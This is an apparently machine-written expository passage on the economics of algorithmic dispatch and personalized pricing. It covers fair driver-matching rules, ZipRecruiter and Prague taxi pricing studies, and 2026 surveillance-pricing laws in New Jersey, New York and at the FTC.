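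Results also depend on when researchers measure pay. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, two of whom worked at Uber, studied what happened after the company raised fares (*Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, 2023). Drivers earned more per trip and at first more per hour, but the hourly gain did not last as they began to work more hours. A study that stopped after a few weeks could have missed this. In Britain, too, some of the extra waiting may come from drivers responding to conditions, and a comparison of two years cannot separate this from the effect of the algorithm.

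Finally, hourly pay is only one part of welfare. Castillo subtracts the value of drivers' time elsewhere from their pay and also counts riders' welfare. Binns and colleagues did not set out to measure passengers' waiting times, which should fall when more drivers are idle. Their audit gives good reason to think many British drivers are worse off, but it cannot show whether total welfare rose or fell.

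### Rules on fares and pay

Governments have regulated both surge pricing and driver pay. Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore have banned or capped surge pricing. Castillo's results suggest that if Houston had required uniform prices, drivers would have gained a little and riders would have lost several times as much, with the poorest riders losing the most.

New York City regulates pay directly, setting a minimum for drivers with a formula based on minutes and miles. A Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-75, requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it. In Britain, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average take rate in December 2024, but not the rate for each trip, so drivers could still miss a rise in Uber's share of the money.

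The Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, wants to end dynamic pay. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp argues for this using interviews with 11 platform workers. Khurram, a London driver, went from 10-hour to 12-hour days to keep up his income, and describes being offered £90 for a 240-mile round trip between Heathrow and Birmingham. These interviews show how dynamic pay can affect a person's life, but not how common such cases are. Sharp also wants unions to have the right to pool workers' data, which would make it possible to repeat the Oxford audit with a larger and more representative sample.

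In December 2025 Parliament approved employment reforms that give people with variable hours a route to secure contracts and let unions into workplaces. Sharp argues that platform workers need more. Dynamic pay and unpaid waiting time continue, although in January 2025 a tribunal ruled that drivers for Addison Lee, another private hire company, are working whenever they are logged in.

A fixed commission would restore the link between fares and pay but would not reduce the time drivers spend waiting for trips, which accounts for most of the measured fall in hourly earnings. Minimum pay for every logged-in hour would address the waiting, because idle drivers would then cost Uber money, but it would also give Uber a reason to limit how many drivers can log in. Drivers who could still log in would earn more per hour, passengers would probably wait longer, and some part-timers would lose the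 work.

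## Deciding which driver gets which trip

Two drivers on the same pay rates can earn very different amounts in an evening if one keeps getting airport runs and the other gets short trips with long pickups. The difference comes from dispatch, which is how the platform assigns requests to drivers.

Computer scientists treat dispatch as a matching problem between free drivers and waiting requests. Each possible pair has a value, such as the fare minus the cost of driving to the pickup. A matching gives each driver at most one request and each request at most one driver. The standard algorithm picks the matching with the largest total value and repeats this for the next batch of requests a minute or so later.

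Suppose Ivo waits in the city center and Mara near the edge of town. Each round brings a long trip with a $20 fare and a short one with an $8 fare, and both drivers return to their usual spots afterwards. After pickup costs, the trips are worth:

| | Long trip | Short trip |
|---|---|---|
| Ivo (center) | $19 | $5 |
| Mara (edge) | $14 | $3 |

The total is $22 if Ivo gets the long trip and $19 if Mara does. Passengers pay $28 either way, so the algorithm saves only $3 in pickup costs by choosing Ivo. To save that $3, it gives Ivo the long trip in every round, and Ivo earns $16 more than Mara each time.

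A maximin rule that looks at each round separately always gives Mara the long trip, because $5 for the worse-paid driver beats $3. If the rule adds up earnings from earlier rounds before comparing, the long trip goes back and forth:

| Rule, after ten rounds | Ivo | Mara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | $190 | $30 | $220 |
| Maximin, each round separately | $50 | $140 | $190 |
| Maximin, counting past earnings | $106 | $96 | $202 |

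Being fair in every round costs more here than being fair over ten rounds, and leaves the drivers less equal.

### Equal hourly income over a month

Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, applied this idea to a taxi company in a large Asian city. They wanted each driver's income to be proportional to time logged in over a period of weeks, so that better days could make up for a bad one. The data cover 1,462 drivers and about 231,000 trips in one month of 2016. The company sent the nearest free taxi to each request. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of the income, and the top fifth received 40%.

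Some of this gap reflects differences in hours worked. Sühr and colleagues simulated the nearest-taxi rule and measured inequality on an index where zero means equality. The result was 0.137 for total income and 0.083 for income per hour. Location may matter less than it does for Ivo and Mara, since Sühr and colleagues found no connection between where drivers were and how many jobs they could get. *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing* (2024), by contrast, attributes income gaps between drivers with similar hours to urban drivers getting more matches than suburban ones.

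Sühr and colleagues replayed the month under other rules. In one, the driver with the lowest hourly income chooses first. Another minimizes a weighted sum of the distance taxis travel to pickups and the gap between each driver's hourly income and the highest so far. They measured income as the length of the trip minus the distance to the pickup.

| Rule | Drivers' total income | Inequality of hourly income | Average pickup distance |
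|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest taxi | (baseline) | 0.083 | 1.6 km |
| Lowest hourly income chooses first | −41.9% | 0.003 | 4.6 km |
| Minimize income gaps only | −2.7% | 0.453 | 1.8 km |
| Equal weight on gaps and pickups | +1.0% | 0.083 | 1.5 km |
| Minimize pickup distance only | +1.0% | 0.082 | 1.5 km |

Letting the lowest earner choose first removed nearly all the inequality, but taxis drove almost three times as far to each pickup. At a constant speed, passengers would have waited almost three times as long. The average trip was only 8.9 km, so the extra driving accounts for the whole loss of income.

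Minimizing income gaps alone made hourly pay far less equal. If a driver earned a lot in a few hours and then logged off, that driver's hourly rate remained the target for everyone else. A single trip also raises a newcomer's hourly average more than a veteran's, so the algorithm kept favoring newcomers, and drivers who had worked more than nine days got almost nothing. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently free.

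Sühr and colleagues report that the equal-weight rule beat the nearest-taxi rule on every measure. But it reduced hourly inequality by only 0.8%, while a rule that ignored drivers' incomes reduced it by 1.2%. The improvement probably comes from planning each batch of pickups together, and partly from where taxis happened to end up, which they call an artifact of the data. The best of the cheap rules, which aimed at equal total income, cut hourly inequality by 6.6%.

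### A guarantee for the worst-off driver

Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, look only at the driver who has earned least. Their algorithm starts from the matching with the largest total and also computes the fairest one, in which the lowest earner's running total is as high as possible. The platform then sets a floor, as a fraction λ of that highest possible minimum. If a driver is below the floor, the algorithm gives that driver the trip from the fairest matching. Another driver may lose that trip and take one from the fairest matching in turn, and so on down the chain. The result always satisfies

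total ≥ 2/(2 + λ) × (largest possible total − nΔ)

where n is the number of drivers and Δ is the most that the value of one request can vary between drivers, because of their pickup costs. Apart from that correction, the loss is at most a fifth when λ is 0.5 and a third when λ is 1. Lesmana and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can promise a better trade-off in every case.

The fraction comes from the chains of swaps, which can end with a request that no driver serves. Dropping a request loses at most λF, where F is the highest possible minimum, and the chain leaves at least two drivers with at least F each. The algorithm therefore loses at most λF for every 2F that remains.

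They tested the method on New York taxi requests from 5 to 7 pm in May 2013. In one batch designed to produce large losses, the worst-off driver's total rose more than sixfold, from 51 to 328 seconds of net driving time, while the overall total fell by less than 6%. The overall total includes invented past earnings, which no matching can change, so the loss was a larger share of the value of the new trips. In simulations of the full two hours with 2,000 taxis, where every driver started from zero, the loss was negligible even at λ = 1.

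Lesmana and colleagues capped passenger waits at 150 seconds in the two-hour simulation and did not report the average. The 150-second figure excludes passengers whose requests the algorithm dropped. They also started taxis near demand and removed up to 4% of requests because the drop-off was far from other pickups, so few drivers were in Mara's position.

### Learned dispatch and a common pool

When several passengers share a car, there are far more possible matchings, and accepting a trip affects which passengers the car can take later. Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, used a neural network to estimate the future value of each car's position and route. They changed the objective from serving the most requests to maximizing total income minus a multiple of the variance of drivers' incomes.

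In tests with 200 drivers and New York taxi requests from 2016, incomes became more equal because they fell at every level. None of the objectives tested raised the lowest incomes above their level under the request-maximizing rule. A variance penalty allows this because, unlike a prioritarian criterion, it treats taking money from the best-paid drivers as an improvement even if nobody receives it.

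The variance penalty sometimes benefited passengers. With only 50 drivers, it increased the number of requests served, both overall and in the worst-served neighborhood, probably because drivers took shorter trips. Raman and colleagues limited pickup delays to five minutes and measured the share of requests served, not average waits.

Their other proposal keeps dispatch the same and redistributes income afterwards. Drivers keep a fixed share of their income and put the rest into a pool, which pays those left with less than their contribution to the group's income. That contribution is the driver's Shapley value, the average amount the driver adds over all the orders in which drivers could join. Ivo adds $19 a round if counted first and $8 if counted after Mara, for an average of $13.50. Mara adds $14 or $3, for an average of $8.50. If both keep half their income, the pool brings them to their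 Shapley values, $135 for Ivo and $85 for Mara after ten rounds, and the total stays at $220. If they keep 90%, the pool is too small to do this, and Ivo ends with $171 and Mara with $49.

In the simulation, drivers who kept 90% of their earnings still took home about 80% more if they doubled their contribution, so they had a reason to work. The same cars pick up the same passengers, so nobody waits longer. Drivers who lose out are actually compensated, whereas the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that compensation be possible.

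### Newer algorithms and the rules platforms use

Researchers have kept refining these methods, mostly in simulation. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (2024) compares its method with Lesmana and colleagues' algorithm using trips from 2016. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a language model for dispatch and favors drivers with lower past earnings.

*RideSkill* (2026), which also builds on language models, tests a similar preference with fleets of 800 to 1,200 vehicles. The preference narrowed income gaps with little downside when idle vehicles stayed where they were. It made less difference when the system also sent idle vehicles to busy areas, because sending them there already helped low earners. Similarly, if Mara also waits in the center, the two drivers together make $24 a round instead of $22, and they can earn $12 each by taking turns.

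The dispatch rules that economists have documented at real companies have different aims. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studies a large Asian ride-hailing platform that gives priority to drivers with high scores. Drivers build up their score over 30 days by working long hours, with extra points at certain times of day, and the app shows them the formula. Favored drivers earn 8% more per hour because they get more requests, shorter waits and fewer cancellations. The paper rules out other explanations, such as faster driving or a better choice of location.

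The priority rule keeps drivers on the road at hours when they would rather stop, because they would lose good trips later if they stopped. In Chen and colleagues' model, abolishing the rule without changing fares would cut total surplus by 7.16% and the platform's revenue by 12.16%. If the platform could reset its fares, it would raise them by 7.79%. Drivers who switched to flexible schedules would gain 3.51% in surplus, while those from outside the city, who tend to work long hours anyway, would lose. Total surplus is therefore higher with the rule, but drivers who want short or irregular hours are worse off. By contrast, surge pricing in Houston and Guangzhou was hardest on those who drove most.

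Chen and Sun (2025), in *More Than a Match*, find that a delivery platform directs more orders to drivers who provide better service, which improves customer satisfaction. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms*, ask whether drivers should be able to refuse trips. They used records from a Singapore taxi company that let drivers choose, and simulated a switch to automatic assignment. In the simulation, average earnings rose and passengers waited less because drivers no longer sat idle hoping for a better trip. The drivers who were best at choosing trips could still have earned less. Drivers may also refuse trips because they are tired or an area feels unsafe.

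### How drivers would respond

The simulations by Sühr, Lesmana, Raman and their colleagues assume that drivers never respond to a new rule by refusing trips, changing their hours or looking for a better place to wait. They also assume that passengers never give up, even when pickups take three times as long. These assumptions matter because a rule that evens out incomes also reduces the reward for waiting in a good place. If Ivo responds by leaving the center to wait beside Mara, the two make $17 a round instead of $22.

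Drivers can also work for several platforms at once. *调查丨开网约车自由，是最美丽的谎言* (2026), a report by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, describes a driver in Shaoxing with seven phones showing different platforms. China had nearly 400 licensed platforms by the end of 2025. A platform that tried to equalize pay per logged-in hour could favor a driver who looks idle but is carrying a rival's passenger.

Measuring the size of these responses would require a field trial. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) warns against using its method without testing the effects on drivers' livelihoods.

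### Equal hourly pay or freedom from envy

Sühr and colleagues assume that drivers are mostly alike in ability, but even drivers of similar ability may work different hours. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) finds that Chicago drivers who work late at night earn more per hour, although the researchers had to infer which trips belonged to the same driver. Equal hourly pay would remove that premium, and fewer people would probably drive at night. *The Value of Flexible Work*, by Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, finds that the lowest pay Uber drivers will accept also changes from hour to hour. Two drivers with the same hourly pay can therefore gain very different amounts of welfare from it.

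Drivers also differ in effort and costs. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) cites a 7% gender gap in Uber drivers' hourly earnings. Driving speed, experience, skill at canceling bad trips, and preferred times and places all contribute to the gap. An equal-pay rule would compensate for all these differences in the same way, whether they reflect a choice or a disadvantage.

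Ma and colleagues aim for a dispatch system in which drivers at the same place and time never envy each other's future earnings. Prices depend on where a trip starts and ends, so a ride to a quiet suburb pays more to make up for the poor prospects there. In their model, this also maximizes total welfare, and drivers do best by accepting every trip as long as the others do too. *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* (2022) first maximizes revenue and then, in a separate step, divides it among drivers so that none envies another. If Ivo and Mara both wait in the center, for example, the platform can move $7 from the long trip to the short one. Each driver is then left with $12, whichever trip they get.

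This test allows Mara to earn less than Ivo if she stays at the edge of town. It removes pay differences caused by luck between drivers in the same position, which seems a better goal than equal pay for everyone who is logged in. But Ma and colleagues assume that drivers have identical costs and don't care where they drive. If Mara stays there to be near a child's school, we have to ask whether she would swap her place, hours and pay together for Ivo's. She may not want to swap, even at $3 a round.

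A platform can't see such preferences directly. In *Ridesharing with Driver Location Preferences* (2019), the platform asks drivers for their favorite area and may penalize strategic behavior. Ma and colleagues note that drivers have used features meant to accommodate their preferences as a way to get better trips.

The Asian platform's priority rule fails Ma and colleagues' version of the test. At seven in the morning, a driver who has worked since four can have a better chance of getting a trip than a driver in the same place who has just started. It is less clear whether the rule fails over a whole month, because the driver who started at seven could have worked the longer schedule and may prefer the shorter one with lower pay. That defense is weaker for a driver who has to be home at four to look after someone.

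## Prices set for each customer

With personalized pricing, a seller charges people different prices for the same thing, depending on what it knows about them. This differs from surge pricing, which multiplies the fare by the same number for everyone in the same place at the same time.

The app seller from the first section had to charge Rosa and Tess the same price. If the seller knows that Rosa would pay up to $10 and Tess up to $4, it can charge each of them exactly that. Tess, who didn't buy the app at the single price of $10, now does. Total surplus rises from $10 to $14, but all of it goes to the seller. If Tess would instead pay up to $6, total surplus stays at $16, but the seller takes the $4 of surplus that Rosa had at the single price of $6.

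Perfect price discrimination means charging each customer the most they would pay. Real sellers can only estimate that amount, and their mistakes leave customers with some surplus. Whether customers end up with more or less surplus than they would at a single price depends on the market.

### From a price experiment to a personal price

A seller can set prices at random to learn how customers react to them. This avoids the difficulty Castillo had with Uber, whose fares were high when many people wanted a ride.

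In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra report such an experiment, which they ran with ZipRecruiter, an American website that helps employers find staff. Employers pay a monthly subscription, which was $99 for small firms when the project began. Between August 28 and September 29, 2015, 7,867 new employers reached the payment page, and each saw one of ten prices from $19 to $399. The share who subscribed was 24% at $99 and 11% at $399, so quadrupling the price lost only a little over half of the customers.

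Before reaching that page, employers had answered questions about their company and the job. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of the answers, such as the state, the type of job and whether it came with health insurance, into 133 yes-or-no variables. In their model, the chance that an employer subscribes at price p is

1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·p))

where a measures how attractive the service is before price comes into it, and b, a negative number, measures how strongly the employer reacts to price. Both depend on the employer's answers. That makes 266 possible effects to estimate from fewer than 8,000 employers, many of which would just reflect chance. Dubé and Misra therefore used a method called LASSO, which sets an effect to zero unless it improves the predictions enough. They repeated the estimate 100 times with different random weights on the employers to see how uncertain it was.

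Serving one more employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the most profitable price is the one that maximizes p times the chance of a sale. Suppose a bakery and a law firm would each have an even chance of subscribing if the service were free (a = 0), but b is −0.01 for the bakery and −0.004 for the law firm. An employer's expected surplus in this model is log(1 + e^(a + b·p)) divided by −b. The results are:

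| | Bakery | Law firm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $228 | $228 | |
| Best personal price | $128 | $320 | |
| Chance of subscribing, single price | 9% | 29% | |
| Chance of subscribing, personal price | 22% | 22% | |
| Expected revenue, single price | $21.2 | $65.3 | $86.5 |
| Expected revenue, personal price | $27.9 | $69.6 | $97.5 |
| Expected surplus, single price | $9.7 | $84.4 | $94.2 |
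| Expected surplus, personal price | $24.6 | $61.4 | $86.0 |

Personal prices raise the seller's revenue by 13% and cut the two customers' combined surplus by 9%. The bakery gains $15 and the law firm loses $23. A utilitarian who counts only the customers would reject the change, but a prioritarian who adds up the logarithms of their surpluses would accept it, because that sum rises from 6.71 to 7.32.

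### What personal prices did at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter's own figures follow the same pattern. All amounts here are estimates per employer who reached the payment page:

| | Prices | Share subscribing | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

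Personal prices bring in 19% more than the best single price, $327, and 86% more than the original price of $99. Employers' total surplus falls by 25%, but 63% of employers get a personal price below $327, so the losses fall on a minority who pay far more.

Without the cap, employers as a group lose $23.81 and ZipRecruiter gains $7.56. The change fails the Kaldor-Hicks test because those who gain could not fully compensate those who lose. With the cap, employers lose $1.94 and ZipRecruiter gains $3.20, so the change passes.

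The capped figures are also more reliable. About a quarter of the uncapped prices are above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the model has to extrapolate how employers would react to them. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, partly because they feared annoying customers.

In October and November 2015, Dubé and Misra tested their prices on new employers. A quarter saw $99, a quarter saw $249, and half saw a personal price of at most $499. ZipRecruiter earned $22.57 per employer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. The 10% gain over $249 had a p-value of 0.069, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The results were close to the model's predictions, but the test could measure only sales and revenue, so the figures for consumer surplus still come from the model.

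### Three baselines for the same prices

The finding that most employers pay less depends on comparing personal prices with $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged. Dubé and Misra chose this baseline because a maturing company should eventually find its most profitable price. ZipRecruiter instead raised its price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept that as its base price until at least 2021.

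| Single price used as the baseline | Employers who pay less with personal prices |
|---|---|
| $99, the original price | None |
| $249, the price ZipRecruiter adopted | Fewer than half |
| $327, the most profitable price | 63% |

The middle row follows from the median personal price of $277, which was higher than the price ZipRecruiter went on to charge. Most employers in the first experiment would therefore have paid more under personal pricing.

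The baseline also affects how much priority to the worse off it takes to approve of personal prices. Dubé and Misra use the Atkinson function, and their results translate directly into the values of g in the first section. Each figure is the change in the equally distributed equivalent:

| Priority to the worse off | Uncapped, against $327 | Capped, against $327 | Capped, against $249 |
|---|---|---|---|
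| g = 0 (plain sum) | −25.0% | −2.0% | −11.5% |
| g = 1 (logarithms) | +1.2% | +16.9% | −1.3% |
| g = 2 | +39.4% | +49.4% | +15.5% |

The verdict on uncapped personal prices compared with a single price of $327 switches at a g of about 0.94. Someone who uses logarithms would therefore narrowly approve of personal prices if the alternative is $327, but would narrowly reject them, even with the cap, if the alternative is $249.

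### Whether the winners were poorer

Employers who got low personal prices tended to be small companies hiring part-time staff, while those who got high prices tended to be larger and to offer full-time jobs with benefits. The typical employer had about 20 employees if its willingness to pay was high and about 10 if it was low. Dubé and Misra suggest one could defend the change as fair if society puts more value on helping small, disadvantaged firms.

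The evidence indicates that the less price-sensitive customers were larger, but not that they were richer. The customers were businesses, and the 12 answers did not cover profits or the owners' incomes. A company with 20 employees and a health plan can be losing money. An employer may also accept a high price because it urgently needs a nurse, even if it is not wealthy.

The prioritarian results have a similar weakness, because they are based only on the surplus each employer gets from ZipRecruiter. A struggling company that depends on the website therefore counts as better off than a rich one with little use for it. If we measured each company's welfare as a whole, $50 more or less from ZipRecruiter would hardly change its welfare weight. The result would then depend on whether the employers who pay less are poorer overall, which nobody has shown.

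### Limiting the data a seller may use

If personal data lets sellers take more from customers, a natural remedy is to let them use less of it. Dubé and Misra show why this can backfire with six customers who would pay $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 for something that costs almost nothing to make:

| What the seller can tell apart | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 | $12 | $3 |
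| The $1 customer from the rest | $1 and $4 | $13 | $3 |
| The $1 customer, the $2 and $3 customers, and the rest | $1, $2 and $4 | $17 | $4 |
| Everyone | $1 to $6 | $21 | $0 |

Customers do best when the seller knows a fair amount about them but not everything. If a law stopped the seller from recognizing the $2 and $3 customers, for example because they belong to a protected group, the seller would price both of them out of the market.

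To see whether this happens at ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra sorted the answers into six groups and recalculated prices for 62 combinations of them. Every combination left employers with less total surplus than the single price of $327, from 87% of it under the best combination to about 70% under the worst. Using all six groups gave employers 1.4% more surplus than using only the state, the benefits and the type of company, so a regulator who banned the other three groups would have made employers slightly worse off, though some other combinations were worse for them still.

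### Taxi rides in Prague

A ride-hailing platform charges passengers and pays drivers, so personal prices can affect both. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies Liftago, a platform for licensed taxis in Prague. When someone requests a ride, Liftago typically asks four nearby drivers to bid for it. The passenger sees each driver's price, waiting time, car and rating, and picks one or declines them all. Liftago keeps 10% of the fare.

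The data cover 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids between September 2016 and June 2018. In 58% to 70% of the auctions, depending on the time of day, passengers had to choose between a cheaper ride and a faster one. Because the same people used the app repeatedly, Buchholz and colleagues could estimate how much each one disliked paying and waiting. A seller here would learn from a customer's past choices rather than from answers on a form. On average, passengers would pay about $14 to avoid an hour of waiting, with large differences between them.

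They also worked out from the bids what each trip cost the driver, including the chance of earning money elsewhere. They then simulated what would happen if Liftago set passengers' fares and drivers' pay itself. With "uniform pricing", fares depend on the drivers' costs but not on who the passenger is. With personal pricing, they also depend on that passenger's sensitivity to price and waiting. The figures are for evening rides on the most common route:

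| | Driver auction | Uniform pricing | Personal pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that become rides | 63% | 47% | 51% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 |
| Passengers' surplus | $1,109,000 | $739,000 | $722,000 |
| Drivers' profit | $1,093,000 | $259,000 | $293,000 |
| Platform's profit | $417,000 | $1,171,000 | $1,262,000 |
| Total | $2,619,000 | $2,168,000 | $2,277,000 |

Compared with uniform pricing, personal pricing makes 62.5% of passengers better off, but total passenger surplus falls slightly. Surplus nearly triples for the passengers most sensitive to price and waiting, and halves for those least sensitive. Drivers gain because lower fares for price-sensitive passengers bring in more rides.

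When the platform sets a price for each customer, drivers lose about three-quarters of their profit and passengers about a third of their surplus, compared with the auction that Liftago actually ran. Nearly all of this loss comes from the platform taking control of prices, which costs passengers $370,000 and drivers $834,000. Using passengers' personal data to set the prices costs passengers another $17,000 and gives drivers back $34,000.

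Buchholz and colleagues report different effects of personal pricing in their abstract and introduction because they use different baselines. In the abstract, they compare it with uniform pricing and report that it lowers consumer surplus by 2.5%, raises total surplus by 5.2% and benefits drivers. In one part of the introduction, they compare it with the auction and report that it lowers total welfare and cuts drivers' profits by 74%.

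Smaller differences remain even with the same baseline. Compared with uniform pricing, the drivers' gain is 11% in the introduction and 13.4% in the detailed results, and the total gain is up to 6.33% in the introduction and 5.1% in the detailed results. The passengers' loss is 2.5% in the abstract and 2.25% in the detailed results. Buchholz and colleagues do not explain these differences, which may come from different runs of the simulation. The direction of each effect is the same throughout.

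The drivers' losses are smaller than they sound, because profit here means pay beyond what the driver's time and car could have earned elsewhere, and drivers spent only about an hour a day on Liftago trips. Most of their income came from passengers they found on the street. A driver who relied on the platform for a living could lose much more.

The results also don't show that personal pricing helps poorer passengers. Passengers surveyed by the platform earned an average of $15.23 an hour, while the average wage in Prague was about $9. People in this fairly well-paid group may ignore the fare because they are rich, they are late, or their employer is paying. The simulation assumes that passengers do not try to influence their future prices. If choosing a fast car raised their later fares, some would choose a slow one to keep those fares down.

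### Why a personal price creates envy and a menu does not

If Rosa pays $10 for the app and Tess pays $4, Rosa would rather have Tess's deal. The same is true whenever two people buy the same thing at different prices. Dubé and Misra note that in a market like ZipRecruiter's, only a single price is envy-free, but that charging one could mean fewer customers and lower consumer surplus. In their estimates, however, the single price of $327 gave employers more total surplus than any form of personal pricing, and almost as many employers bought at that price.

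A seller can charge different amounts without creating envy if everybody chooses from the same menu. Suppose an app offers Rosa and Tess a car in three minutes for $8 or in nine minutes for $6. Rosa would pay 50 cents to avoid each minute of waiting, or $3 for the six minutes, so she takes the fast car for $2 more. Tess would pay only 20 cents a minute, or $1.20, so she takes the slow one. Neither wants to swap, since each could have had the other's ride at the same price.

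Lyft already gives a discount to passengers who are willing to wait, and Uber charges extra for a faster pickup. When Buchholz and colleagues simulated a similar menu of prices and waiting times for Liftago, passengers gained 1.65% compared with uniform pricing, the platform gained 0.72% and drivers lost 3.77%. The menu captures a significant portion of the profits from personal pricing, as they write in the abstract, if the platform would otherwise personalize only by sensitivity to waiting. If it can also use sensitivity to price, the menu captures less than a tenth of the extra profit, so a platform with good data would have a strong reason to set personal prices instead.

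The envy test does not account for why Tess values her time at 20 cents a minute. She may be happy to wait, or she may hate waiting as much as Rosa does and need the $2 for food. With Rosa's income, she might have taken the fast car. The standard argument that market choices are free of envy assumes equal budgets, which Rosa and Tess do not have. If Tess compares whole situations, including income, she may well envy Rosa. With a menu, neither can complain that the seller treated them differently, but the difference in their incomes still determines who waits.

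A seller can also make the slow option worse so that more people pay for the fast one. Everyone would still prefer their own choice to the other, so the menu would pass the test, even though people who keep the slow option would wait longer than necessary.

### The law in late 2026

Nobody knows how many companies set personal prices. When Dubé and Misra reviewed the evidence, they found few documented examples, and earlier research suggested that small gains might be the reason. One study found that using demographic data to tailor prices would raise Netflix's profits by only 0.8%. The 19% estimate for ZipRecruiter suggests that companies could gain more.

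Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's ban on surveillance pricing for groceries on July 23, 2026, and ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls it one of the strongest in the country. The ban covers prices based on personal data that companies collect online or through cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also put a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels. These labels let a store change its prices instantly.

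Connecticut, Maryland, Seattle and New York City also restrict surveillance pricing. In June 2026, New York State's legislature passed a ban covering certain products and services and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill would have made New York the third state with a ban at the time, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. Unlike New Jersey, New York did not restrict digital price tags, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*.

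The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, has taken a narrower approach. On August 19, 2026, it voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on personalized pricing, with comments open until September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The statement's main point, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), is that a company may be breaking the law if it sets prices using personal data without clearly telling consumers, when they reasonably expect the price not to depend on that data. The FTC says it has no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, as MLex's *US FTC seeking input on enforcement policy on personalized pricing* (2026) reports.

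On October 28, the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a market study, and the FTC has not accused any of the nine of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*), so the answers are due around mid-December.

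In its orders, the FTC also asks the ride-hailing and delivery companies how they set workers' pay. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, wants to know whether companies use personal data to find the highest price a customer will pay and the lowest pay a worker will accept (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). If the companies answer in full, the FTC will have the kind of evidence that Uber drivers in Britain had to assemble from their own data requests.

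A disclosure rule gives customers a chance to shop elsewhere, but it does not stop a seller with no close rivals from charging personal prices. A ban does stop this, so assessing a ban requires asking what the seller would charge instead.

### Would a ban raise most people's prices?

The two studies provide an argument against banning personal pricing. A seller that must charge everyone the same will pick the single price that earns it most. At ZipRecruiter, that would mean a higher price for 63% of employers. In Prague, 62.5% of passengers would be worse off and fewer people would ride. Dubé and Misra do not advocate personal pricing as a way to raise welfare, but they warn that laws treating it as harmful in itself may have unintended consequences.

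Supporters of a ban can reply that personal prices leave the customers in both studies worse off as a group, so the minority would gain more from a ban than the majority would lose. This reply works if every dollar counts equally, but it is weaker if the worse off get priority, unless the people with low personal prices turn out not to be poorer.

They can also question the baseline, because companies do not always charge the most profitable single price. ZipRecruiter settled on $249 because it would earn almost as much and managers thought customers would accept it more easily. If a ban leads to a price like that, most employers in the first experiment would be better off than with personal prices.

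Competition could change the result in either direction. Both studies model a seller that can ignore how rivals respond, which a supermarket can't do. Personal prices might help a supermarket win its rivals' customers, or might make it easier to overcharge its own. Dubé and Misra also caution that household shoppers may notice and resent personal prices more than employers do. Neither study covers groceries, the main target in New Jersey, or compares rich and poor households.

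Some objections to personal pricing do not depend on who pays less. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, treats personal pricing as one result of a larger problem, the mass collection of data about people's browsing and movements. Personal prices make such data more valuable, so a ban could protect privacy even if it raised some prices. Sellers may also rely on traits that most people think should not affect a price. Dubé and Misra cite a study that found sports card dealers used customers' minority status to guess what they would pay.

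One compromise would be to allow personal discounts but ban personal surcharges. ZipRecruiter's $499 cap worked somewhat like this, preserving the low prices and cutting employers' total loss from 25% to 2%. But ZipRecruiter's managers chose that cap themselves. Under a discount-only law, a seller could raise its official price to $1,000 and give almost everyone a discount, so the law would also have to limit the official price.

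A ban on personal prices would not stop a seller from running experiments to find a higher price for everyone. ZipRecruiter could have found the $327 price this way without knowing anything about individual employers. Raising the price from $99 to $327 would cost employers between $27 and $58 of surplus each on average, since the share who subscribe would fall from 25% to 12%. Then switching to personal prices would cost them another $24, or $2 with the cap.

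## Tax schedules designed by learning algorithms

Unlike the companies in the previous sections, a government can set taxes with the stated aim of improving welfare, which is one reason many economists would leave redistribution to taxes. Several research groups have tested whether a learning algorithm can find a better tax schedule than those derived from economic theory. Who pays depends largely on what the algorithm is set to maximize.

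### The best top rate

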